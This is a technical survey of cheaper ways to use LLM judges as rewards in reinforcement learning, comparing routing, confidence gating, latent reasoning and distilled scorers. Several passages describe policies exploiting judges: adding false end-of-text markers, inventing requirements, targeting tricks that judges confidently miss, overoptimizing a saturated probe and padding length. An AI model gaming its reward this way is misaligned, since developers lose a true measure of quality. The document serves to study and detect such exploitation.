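Prefix caching shouldn't affect the reward, because the judge still works from the same text. The other methods can change what the policy learns.

A rubric written before training gives the policy a fixed target. If many rubrics reward evidence, for example, the policy may find a phrase that sounds like evidence and use it everywhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested rubrics written by their gold judge, the stronger model that supplied the trusted scores. The rubrics raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policy still learned to exploit the non-reasoning judge. They didn't test rubrics that changed during training, so it's unclear whether keeping the rubrics fixed contributed to the exploitation.

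Stored scores can preserve a judge's mistakes after a developer has fixed them. For example, if the judge used to overrate answers that claim to be accurate, the old scores for those answers still reward the claim. The system should discard stored scores whenever the judge's model, instructions or rubric changes. Random errors also persist, because the system reuses the judge's first score instead of scoring the answer again. These risks are inferred from how stored scores work, not observed in a training experiment.

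Fewer comparisons make rankings noisier, but Yang and colleagues' results don't clearly show that this harms training. *BracketRank* (2026), a paper on ranking documents with language models, found that a knockout tournament between groups of documents produced better rankings than comparing every group with every other. It attributes this to noise from too many comparisons. Independent errors should average out as comparisons increase, so the result may depend on how that system combines its verdicts.

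Comparing all pairs doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors either. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a policy on all-pairs comparisons from a reasoning judge, and the policy learned to add false end-of-text markers and invent requirements that its own answer met.

A developer can measure the ranking noise before training. If the judge compares all pairs in 300 groups of eight answers, the developer can use the recorded verdicts to simulate each scheme that makes fewer calls and count how many advantages change sign. The comparisons take 8,400 judge calls, which is fewer than three steps of all-pairs training would use at 128 prompts per step.

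## Reasoning only where it is needed

Many comparisons between a policy's answers are easy. If one answer explains what a rental deposit is for and another discusses car hire, a scorer that uses little compute will rank them correctly, and a thousand tokens of reasoning would only confirm the result. A developer can therefore reserve the reasoning judge for harder comparisons, provided the system can identify them without reasoning about them first.

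### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a comparison model that takes little compute with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The comparison model, which has eight billion parameters, reads a prompt and two answers and outputs two numbers without generating any text. One number, p, estimates how much better the first answer is than the second. The other, u, measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

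The uncertainty, u, depends on how far the pair is from the model's training data of 6,766 pairs ranked by people. The model represents each pair internally as a list of 4,096 numbers. After training, it makes one more pass over the training pairs to record which regions of the space of these lists they cover. For a new pair in a well-covered region, u is close to 1, and it grows as the pair gets further from the training pairs. Two answers of nearly equal quality don't raise u by themselves, because people would disagree about them too and a stronger judge couldn't resolve the disagreement.

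The routing rule for answers i and j is:

d(i, j) = p(i, j) if u(i, j) ≤ threshold

d(i, j) = J(i, j) if u(i, j) > threshold

J is DeepSeek-R1's verdict converted to a number: 2 if answer i is better, −2 if answer j is better and 0 for a tie. On the cheap model's scale, a difference of 2 means about an 88% chance that the first answer is better. Because both kinds of verdict are on the same scale, they can go into the same advantage, which is an answer's average difference from the other K − 1 answers in its group:

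advantage of i = sum of d(i, j) over the other answers / (K − 1)

Suppose the lightweight model scores answer A above B by 0.5 and above C by 1.1, but its comparison of A and D is uncertain. If DeepSeek-R1 ranks A above D, A's advantage is (0.5 + 1.1 + 2) / 3 = 1.2.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on RewardBench at several thresholds. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

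| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Run time, uncertain pairs | Run time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 86% of the improvement from sending all of them, in 55% of the time. The time did not fall as much as the number of calls because uncertain pairs take longer to judge. When 24.1% of the pairs were sent, uncertain pairs added 433 seconds to the run, while the same number of random pairs added 254. Routing by uncertainty still did better in about the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random routing. These times also depend on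 the service that hosted DeepSeek-R1, which accepted only 200 requests per minute.

On the harder RM-Bench, accuracy was 68.0% with no calls, 81.9% with 44.1% of pairs sent and 88.1% with all of them.

### Training a policy with routing

Xu and colleagues then trained eight-billion-parameter policies on 19,456 prompts, with four answers per prompt. The table shows the policies' results on two benchmarks in which a language model compares their answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

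| Reward | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| No routing | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| Uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Uncertain pairs | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% |
| Uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| Random pairs | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

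Routing by uncertainty did better than random routing on both benchmarks at every threshold, but the differences are small. Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from training with the lower-compute model alone, which added 3.6 points. Sending 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 added another 1.7 points, but each score has a margin of error of about two points. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain routing achieved.

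The number of calls saved depends on the group size. Four answers make six pairs, so sending 18.3% of them takes about 1.1 calls per prompt, compared with four to score each answer once. But 16 answers make 120 pairs, and the same share takes 22 calls, more than the 16 to score each answer. Comparing answers in a circle, as described earlier, would reduce this to about three.

Routing also reduces waiting time less than it reduces calls. If each pair has an independent 18.3% chance of going to the judge, about 70% of groups of four must wait for at least one verdict. The true share is probably lower, since uncertain pairs are likely to cluster on the same prompts. A developer who hosts the judge also has to keep its weights in memory however few calls it receives, though fewer GPUs may be enough.

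### Letting one judge decide when to reason

Routing needs two models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, used a single judge with 14 billion parameters that gives a quick verdict first and reasons only if it is unsure. The quick verdict is one token, A or B. The judge's confidence is the gap between the log probabilities it assigned to the two tokens:

confidence = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

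If the confidence reaches a threshold, the quick verdict is final. Otherwise, the judge reconsiders both answers in writing and gives a second verdict. At the default threshold of 5, the judge skips reasoning only when it assigns one verdict a probability of at least 99.3%, or at least 148 times that of the other.

A judge that has already chosen A may simply justify that choice. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues trained their judge on two copies of every pair, one starting with the verdict A and one with B, and rewarded only the final verdict. But this step seems to have had little effect. A version trained without it averaged 82.7% over three benchmarks when it always reasoned, and the full version averaged 82.9%.

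Without any reasoning, the full version averaged 76.8%. With the threshold at 5, it averaged 81.1%, a gain about 70% as large as the gain from always reasoning. The next table gives results at different thresholds.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Pairs reasoned about | Tokens written per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3 | 10.2% | 105 | 93.5% |
| RewardBench | 5 | 32.7% | 298 | 94.2% |
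| RewardBench | 7 | 74.2% | 560 | 94.3% |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 16.7% | 219 | 81.3% |
| RM-Bench | 5 | 41.3% | 505 | 84.9% |
| RM-Bench | 7 | 76.1% | 784 | 87.2% |
| JudgeBench | 3 | 34.4% | 610 | 65.6% |
| JudgeBench | 5 | 66.1% | 1,114 | 67.1% |
| JudgeBench | 7 | 89.8% | 1,459 | 66.0% |

The best threshold depends on the task. Raising it from 5 to 7 nearly doubled the tokens on RewardBench and added 0.1 points, while the same change added 2.3 points on RM-Bench. Small differences in this table may not mean much, because the paper's main results give 92.4% for RewardBench and 81.9% for RM-Bench at the same threshold of 5.

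Here, too, the uncertain pairs need the most reasoning. On RewardBench, the judge wrote about 1,020 tokens for each pair it reasoned about at a threshold of 3, and about 755 at a threshold of 7, which includes easier pairs. If this trend holds, reasoning about every pair would take around 720 tokens per pair on average. Reasoning about only the most uncertain third therefore saves nearly 60% of the tokens, rather than two thirds.

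Zhu and colleagues do not report training a policy with this judge. In GRPO, its savings would again depend on the number of comparisons. At 298 tokens per pair, comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight would take about 8,300 tokens, slightly more than the 7,900 or so needed to score each answer once at 982 tokens.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, a model that measures uncertainty by sampling. It first produces five short answers. If at least four agree, it returns the shared answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model selects the best.

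On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, 58% of problems needed no reasoning. Xue and colleagues report that skipping it on those problems cut average latency by 62% and computation by 49%, with no loss of accuracy, compared with always reasoning. In their ablation on the same problems, however, always reasoning increased latency by 55% and computation by 49%, and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The two sets of results don't match, because a 62% cut in latency would mean that always reasoning takes 163% longer.

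The savings were also measured on problem solving, and they may not carry over to judging. Five wrong answers to a mathematics problem will often differ, so agreement is informative. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so if a judge picked at random five times, at least four of its verdicts would agree 37.5% of the time. CAMEL avoids this problem by reading the probabilities of the verdicts directly, which needs only one token. Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train E-GRM itself, but they don't report using it as the reward for another model.

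### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A developer who wants the judge to reason about every answer can shorten the reasoning instead, for example by training the judge at a lower effort setting. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, replace the written reasoning with a much shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers). Their judge, LatentGRM, compares two answers against a rubric and writes only its verdict in words.

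A language model already converts every token it reads into a vector. LatentGRM's vectors are weighted mixtures of these, so one vector can combine information from several words. The judge learns to produce them in two stages:

1. An encoder reads a written evaluation and divides it into chunks of about eight tokens, preferably ending where a sentence or clause ends. For each chunk, it produces one vector. A decoder receives the vectors up to some point and has to reconstruct the rest of the written evaluation and the verdict, which forces the vectors to keep the important information.
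2. The judge starts from the trained decoder. It learns to produce the series of vectors itself from the prompt, the rubric and the two answers, and then to give the verdict. The encoder is no longer needed.

During judging, each new vector goes back into the model as the next input, as a written token would. Adding random noise to the mixtures produces different series of vectors, so the judge can still vote several times.

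Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes out its reasoning, using the same base model and training data for both.

| Eight-billion-parameter judge | Average accuracy, one vote | Average accuracy, five votes | Steps per vote on RewardBench Chat | Time for 716 comparisons, five votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 65.0 | 68.1 | 660 | 540 s |
| Vectors | 66.7 | 69.0 | 74 | 88 s |

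Across four benchmark domains, LatentGRM took 8.9 to 9.2 times fewer steps and 6.1 to 7.0 times less time. A vector takes about as long to generate as a token, but the judge still has to read the whole input, so time falls less than the number of steps. On RewardBench Chat, five votes using vectors take about 370 steps in total, fewer than one written evaluation.

LatentGRM maintained accuracy, but its apparent improvement over the written judge with five votes comes almost entirely from one of the eight domains, where it scored 87.5 and the written judge scored 81.1. Both averaged 66.3 over the other seven. LatentGRM scored lower on ordinary chat (89.9 against 91.8) and higher on hard chat (73.0 against 70.5).

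The vectors appear to carry the judge's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion in a rubric so that it favoured a particular answer, and recorded the vectors the judge produced. When they fed those vectors back in with the original rubric, the verdict still moved towards the favoured answer.

Written reasoning can help developers find out why a judge keeps rewarding a strange answer, but they can't read the vectors. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate interpreter to turn the vectors back into text. In 94% of 607 test cases, it recovered every judgment about whether an answer met a criterion. However, those vectors came from the encoder, which had read the written evaluation, so the result doesn't show how accurately the interpreter would explain vectors that the judge produced without it, especially for the unusual answers that appear when a policy exploits its reward. The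 reported times don't include the interpreter, which a developer could run on a small sample.

Yuan and colleagues mention policy training only as a possible use. LatentGRM applies the same process to every pair, so a policy has no gate to get around, although it could still exploit LatentGRM's errors.

### Errors that never reach the judge

Routing and gating work only if the quick verdict is uncertain when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues checked this at a threshold of 5, and also made the judge reason about the pairs it had confidently misjudged.

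| Benchmark | Share of verdicts that were confident | Wrong when confident | Wrong when uncertain | Confident errors fixed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 8 of 48 |

Confidence clearly helps identify errors in the quick verdict, but on RM-Bench about a third of those errors were confident. Reasoning corrects some of the uncertain errors and none of the confident ones, which then make up roughly 40% to 50% of the errors that remain.

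The judge corrected one error but missed a similar one. When a user asked how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, the quick verdict favoured a refusal over a harmless crafting guide. Its confidence was only 0.13, so the judge reasoned about the pair and reversed the verdict. Another user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property, and the quick verdict favoured a refusal over sensible advice about permits and asbestos. Its confidence was 5.62, so the judge did not reason about the pair and the error stood. When Zhu and colleagues forced it to reason about this pair, it still preferred the refusal.

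During training, the policy can learn to exploit these confident errors. Suppose a trick adds b points to the cheap scorer's reward, and the system sends answers containing it to the judge with probability e. If the judge gives the trick no credit, the average gain is:

average gain = b (1 − e)

One trick might add 2 points but look unusual, so that 80% of the answers containing it go to the judge, while another adds only 1 point but looks ordinary, so that 5% do. Without routing, the first trick earns more. With routing, if the judge gives no credit for either trick, the first earns 0.4 points on average and the second earns 0.95. Routing has roughly halved the most that the policy can gain from a trick, from 2 points to 0.95, but it has also steered the policy towards the trick that the judge rarely sees.

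For this reason, benchmark results probably overstate how well a gate protects a training run.

How a system measures uncertainty should affect when it calls the reasoning judge. Xu and colleagues' measure rises when answers look unlike the training data, so a policy that drifts into strange text should trigger more calls. CAMEL's confidence measure doesn't depend on how familiar the text is, and a judge can be very sure about text unlike anything it has seen. But Xu and colleagues' measure doesn't help with errors the non-reasoning model makes on familiar-looking text, such as preferring a polished style to correct content.

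RM-Bench has a hard subset that tests for this weakness. Xu and colleagues' low-compute model scored 44.9% on it, below random guessing. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hard subset to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair. Routing therefore achieved 60% of the possible gain on the hard subset, compared with 69% over the whole benchmark.

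Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of calls within a service's limit. This would prevent delays but raise the threshold just when the policy starts to produce more unfamiliar answers. A developer who does this should at least record how many pairs would have gone to the judge under the original threshold.

Their training runs don't show whether policies learn to exploit confident errors. The runs lasted only about 76 updates, and the published scores are for the finished policies, so they wouldn't reveal whether quality rose and then fell during training. The final policies did at least score higher than the one trained without routing.

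### Checking confident verdicts

The simplest precaution is to also send the judge a random sample of confident pairs. This barely changes the incentive by itself. If the system checks 5% of confident pairs, a trick still yields 95% of the reward it otherwise would.

The developer can correct for this by giving each checked pair more weight. If the system checks a share r of confident pairs, the difference it uses for a checked pair is:

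d = p + (J − p) / r

The average of d over checked and unchecked pairs equals the judge's verdict, so the trick is no longer rewarded on average. But the correction is very noisy. If the cheap model gives a trick +1, the judge gives it −2, and the system checks 5% of pairs, the 95% that go unchecked still get +1 and the rest get −59. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would shrink these rare corrections and undo much of their effect.

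Random checks are more useful as a warning. In Xu and colleagues' largest run, about 1,260 of the 1,536 pairs in each batch stayed with the faster model. Checking 5% of them would add 63 judge calls per batch to the existing 276. If the judge normally disagrees with 10% of confident verdicts, ten batches of checks should produce about 63 disagreements. If a new trick raised the rate to 20%, there would be about 126, far more than chance would explain. The developer could then read those answers, lower the threshold, or stop the run.

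Xu and colleagues' random-routing runs come closest of these experiments to testing random escalation. They scored 26.5, 27.7 and 28.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.1 for no routing. This gives little support to random escalation as a way to improve the reward, though the differences are within the margin of error. The random calls also replaced the calls on uncertain cases instead of being added to them, and nobody used the judge's disagreements to look for tricks.

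Another option is to retrain the faster model on the judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues call this a natural extension of their method, but they didn't test it. Retraining should make the faster model more accurate on the new kinds of answers the policy writes, and reduce the number of calls to the judge over time. If the new training data contains only escalated pairs, though, it has no direct examples of confident errors. Adding the randomly checked pairs would address this. The faster model may also become confident about more pairs without becoming right about all of them, which continuing the random checks after each round of retraining would reveal.

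It might be more efficient for the reasoning judge to check the answers that training is about to reinforce most, because confident scoring errors do the most damage there. A successful trick raises an answer's score, so it should often appear in the highest-scoring answer in a group. In the example run, with 128 prompts and eight answers each, judging only the top answer for each prompt would add 128 calls per step, an eighth of the calls needed to judge every answer. This would miss good answers that the initial scoring model underrates, and the proposal is untested here.

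All of these checks require a judge that doesn't share the mistakes of the model that judges without reasoning. In CAMEL, where the same model gives both verdicts, reasoning fixed only about a sixth of the confident errors on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and 44% on RM-Bench. A developer using a gated judge should therefore send the random checks to a different, stronger model. The extra compute is manageable when that model sees only a few percent of the pairs.

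## Replacing the judge with a distilled scorer

Unlike the methods above, distillation takes the reasoning judge out of the training run. The judge grades a sample of answers before training, and a scorer that needs less compute learns to reproduce those grades. The scorer then grades every rollout. *AgentTune* (2026) describes an agent-training toolkit that keeps hosted judges out of the training loop because a call per rollout adds a lot of delay for little gain. The toolkit offers a compact distilled text classifier instead.

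### How distillation works

A developer distills a judge in five steps:

1. Collect answers to prompts like those in the training run, ideally written by the policy itself.
2. Have the judge grade them. It can reason at length, because it sees each answer only once.
3. Train the scorer to predict the grades, and keep some graded answers aside to measure how well the two agree.
4. Freeze the scorer, so that its standards stay the same during training.
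5. Use the scorer on every rollout.

A scorer can read a language model's internal states, but step 4 rules out reading them from the policy. Although that would save loading a second model, it would let the policy raise its reward by changing its internal states without improving its answers. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, avoids this by reading the states from a frozen reference model.

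The developer also has to decide what the scorer should copy. The simplest choice is the judge's final score. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to predict the ratings that much larger models would give a chain of reasoning for wordiness and difficulty. Adding these scores to the usual reward for correct answers raised a policy's accuracy from 78.8% to 81.4% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, though the AIME gain is only two more problems out of 30.

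If the judge uses a rubric, the scorer can learn to reproduce its verdict on each criterion. With or without a rubric, the scorer can output a number without generating any text.

A scorer can also learn to imitate the judge's written reasoning. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, collected six models' answers to about 130,000 instructions and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B check them in writing. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, less than a quarter of QwQ-32B's size, on these checks. Policies trained with the smaller model did about as well as those trained with QwQ-32B. But the smaller model still has to generate text for every verdict, which makes it slower than a scorer that outputs only a number. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the cost of distilling an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind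 at about $340, including $130 for 10,000 examples from Gemini 2.5. The next section covers whether copying the reasoning also makes a scorer harder to exploit.

*Codifying the Judge* (2026) instead distills a judge into short programs, then uses the programs to label data for a reward model. Labeling 20,000 pairs this way cost about a fiftieth as much in API fees as labeling them with GPT-4. Reward models trained on the programs' labels also scored about four points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's. The paper doesn't train a policy with the reward model.

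### Three ways to read a verdict

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small models could reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts on rubric criteria. The main test used science questions with 6 to 11 weighted criteria each. GPT-4o wrote a short justification before each yes-or-no verdict, but the small models copied only the verdicts.

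Each small model reads the question, the answer and one criterion. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting a verdict from it:

- The model writes its verdict, and a program extracts it from the text.
- The model writes nothing, and the scorer compares the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. CAMEL's quick verdict, described earlier, works in a similar way.
- A small classifier called a probe predicts the verdict from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model that represents the text it has read.

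The probe takes the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. Training changes only w and b, about 2,000 numbers for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and leaves the language model itself alone.

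The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the probe gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 0.67. Because the probabilities vary continuously, two answers rarely tie.

The table shows how well each method agreed with GPT-4o on questions held back from training. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "satisfied" and "not satisfied" verdicts. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

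| Model size | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest probe agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the largest model's written verdicts did. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts were mostly too generous. For example, one question asked how stars release energy, and a criterion required the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The answer said only that stars turn hydrogen into helium by nuclear fusion. The model passed it on this criterion in its written verdict, while the probe and GPT-4o both failed it.

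Part of the probe's lead comes from training on GPT-4o's labels, which the other two methods did not use. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on those labels, its written verdicts improved from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe. On a second dataset, where every rubric had exactly six criteria, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts reached a weighted accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.875 for the probe. So a small model can learn to write good verdicts, at least when the rubrics have a regular format.

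### Training a policy with the probe

For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted a new probe on 500 answers. GPT-4o gave 3,766 verdicts on them, which cost about $2.43. The probe with 0.835 agreement had used 2,400 answers, but extra data helped only modestly, raising agreement from 0.805 with 100 training questions to 0.834 with 1,000.

They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy several times, changing only the scorer. Each run lasted 800 steps, with eight prompts per step and four answers per prompt. After training, GPT-4o graded each policy's answers to 100 new questions.

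| Scorer used in training | Policy score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe scored highest, but its interval overlaps widely with that of the policy trained on written verdicts. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test questions, and a second training run with the same scorer might have given a different result. The safer conclusion is that the probe did about as well as the larger judge.

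The probe took 2.33 hours of judge time, compared with 24.98 for the larger judge, but the whole run shortened only from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes. Judge time counts parallel calls separately, and both runs still had to sample answers and update the policy. The figures are consistent with about ten judge calls running at once. In that case, written verdicts would have taken up about 2.6 hours of the run and the probe about 0.2, with 8.6 hours of other work in both. On that estimate, even an instant scorer would have shortened the run by only 23%, compared with the 21% the probe achieved.

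The larger judge wrote only a verdict for each criterion. A judge that reasoned first would have taken longer, so replacing it should save more time.

### How soon labeling pays for itself

The number of rollouts needed to recover the cost of distillation is:

break-even rollouts = (labeling + training the scorer) / (judge's cost per rollout − scorer's cost per rollout)

If the judge that labels the data would otherwise have graded the rollouts, labeling 500 answers costs as much as judging 500 rollouts. A scorer that uses almost no compute therefore recovers the labeling cost after about 500 rollouts. Xie and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per step, so the scorer breaks even after 16 steps, or 2% of the run. At the same price per answer, having GPT-4o grade all 25,600 rollouts would have cost about $124.

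Fitting the probe adds little time. At the speed Xie and colleagues measured during validation, running the small model on all 3,766 examples would take about five minutes.

A local judge has no API bill, so the saving from replacing it comes from the shorter run. The training costs in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* imply a price of roughly $2.40 to $3.00 per hour for an Nvidia H100. At that price, finishing 2 hours 20 minutes sooner would save about $6 to $7 even on a single GPU, so one run would still recover the $2.43 spent on labels.

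Labels can cost far more, as they did for HRM, the step-by-step reward model mentioned earlier. A developer who has already trained one policy with a judge can avoid much of this cost by saving the judge's verdicts and reusing them as free labels for the next run.

### When a more accurate scorer trains a worse policy

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter probes agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe did, but the policies trained with them scored lower. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes' scores were saturated, meaning so close to the maximum that they barely distinguished between answers. They examined eight groups of four answers from the end of each of three runs.

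| Scorer | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The logistic function saturates easily. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 8 to 9 raises the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. Two answers can therefore receive almost the same reward even when the probe's scores for them differ clearly before the logistic function is applied.

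*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found a similar effect in experiments. A reward model that ranked answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models with more varied scores.

If the run divides by the group's standard deviation, differences of 0.0005 instead become full-sized advantages, even if they are only noise.

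Saturation may not be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues measured it only at step 800, after a full run of training the policy to score well on the probe, so it could be a result of the training going wrong as well as a cause. The result with the 8-billion-parameter probe looks like overoptimization. The probe gave its policy's answers an average of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave that policy 0.506 on the test questions. One test answer, which GPT-4o scored at 0, contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. The published figures leave out the 4-billion-parameter probe, so its weaker result may have another cause.

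A developer can check for saturation before training by scoring a few hundred groups of answers from the starting policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures the share of answer pairs with identical rewards and the share of groups in which every reward is the same. These measures suit judges that give whole-number scores, but they would miss the saturated probe, whose rewards differed slightly. The standard deviation of rewards within each group would show that saturation. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* similarly measures how much the exact reward varies under the starting policy. Repeating the check during training matters because a scorer that separates early answers well may saturate as the answers improve.

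The training data can also help the reward model separate answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that GRPO makes. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains its reward model to do this with a good chain of reasoning and altered versions of it for the same problem. Using w · h + b directly as the reward would preserve differences that the logistic function flattens, but it would remove the upper limit on the reward a policy could get by exploiting the scorer. Xie and colleagues didn't report testing this.

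### What the comparison leaves open

GPT-4o supplied the probe's labels and also graded the final policies. If GPT-4o scores some kind of answer too highly, the probe can learn to do the same, and the policy trained with it will then score well in the final test for giving that kind of answer rather than for giving better ones. The written-verdict judge was not trained on GPT-4o's outputs, so the test may favour the probe.

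That judge was also a weak baseline. It had not been trained for grading, and its agreement was 0.609, compared with 0.708 for the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model. No run used GPT-4o to grade every rollout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much quality the policy lost when a probe replaced the original judge. All the runs started from the same Qwen3 policy, and the scorers came from the same model family.

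Xie and colleagues ran a blind human comparison of 100 pairs of answers. The annotator preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe in 72 cases and the untrained policy in 6, called 13 ties, and was unsure about 9. Where both the annotator and GPT-4o had a preference, they agreed in 69 of 72 cases. Training also raised the policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, from 33.5% to 38.8%.

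These checks make it unlikely that training only taught the policy to produce responses that GPT-4o favors. But both compare the trained policy with the untrained one, so they don't show whether the probe trains better policies than the larger judge does. The annotators were also members of the research team.

### Replacing a 32-billion-parameter judge

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, compared a distilled scorer with the judge it copied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to check factual claims by breaking each one into smaller questions and answering them from a document. The judge, Qwen3-32B, assessed each rollout on several criteria, including whether the document could answer each question and whether the answers together supported the right verdict.

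Eight classifiers replaced the judge, each built on ModernBERT-large, a text encoder with about 400 million parameters. Each classifier learned one of the judge's tasks from verdicts recorded in earlier runs, with 1,200 to 250,000 examples per task.

| | Qwen3-32B as judge | Eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| GPUs | 2 H100s | 1 H100 |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
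| Accuracy on nine familiar benchmarks | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Accuracy on CoverBench | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 77.0 | 76.4 |

The run finished 60% sooner, compared with 21% in the probe study, probably because the larger judge had taken up much more of each step. Accuracy fell slightly on all three measures. The benchmarks have labeled answers, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's scores. However, the reward also included a direct check of whether the policy reached the correct verdict, which would have limited the damage from a poor scorer. That check isn't possible for tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter.

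Training the classifiers took about 24 H100-hours. Each run with them uses 192 fewer GPU-hours than a run with the judge, so the savings equal the training time after an eighth of a run. Over K runs, the classifiers take 24 + 48K GPU-hours, including training, and the judge takes 240K. The saving is 70% for one run and 78% for five. These figures exclude any compute used to produce the labels, because Roy Dipta and colleagues already had them.

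### PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller scorer, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. PrefBERT reads a reference answer and the policy's answer together and predicts a rating, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. They trained it on 19,000 rated answers from two public collections. According to *Codifying the Judge*, GPT-4 produced the labels in one of these collections, Prometheus, so PrefBERT appears to be at least partly a distilled judge.

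Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter policies on open-ended questions and instructions, using either PrefBERT or an ordinary 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Policy | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 words |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 words |
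| Trained with the larger reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 words |

GPT-4 rated the two trained policies almost equally, but people much preferred the one trained with PrefBERT. The larger reward model favoured long answers, and within 60 steps the policy trained with it was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. In one example, where the prompt asked for 66 words, the reward model scored a 688-word answer above a 58-word one, while PrefBERT and a human annotator strongly preferred the shorter answer.

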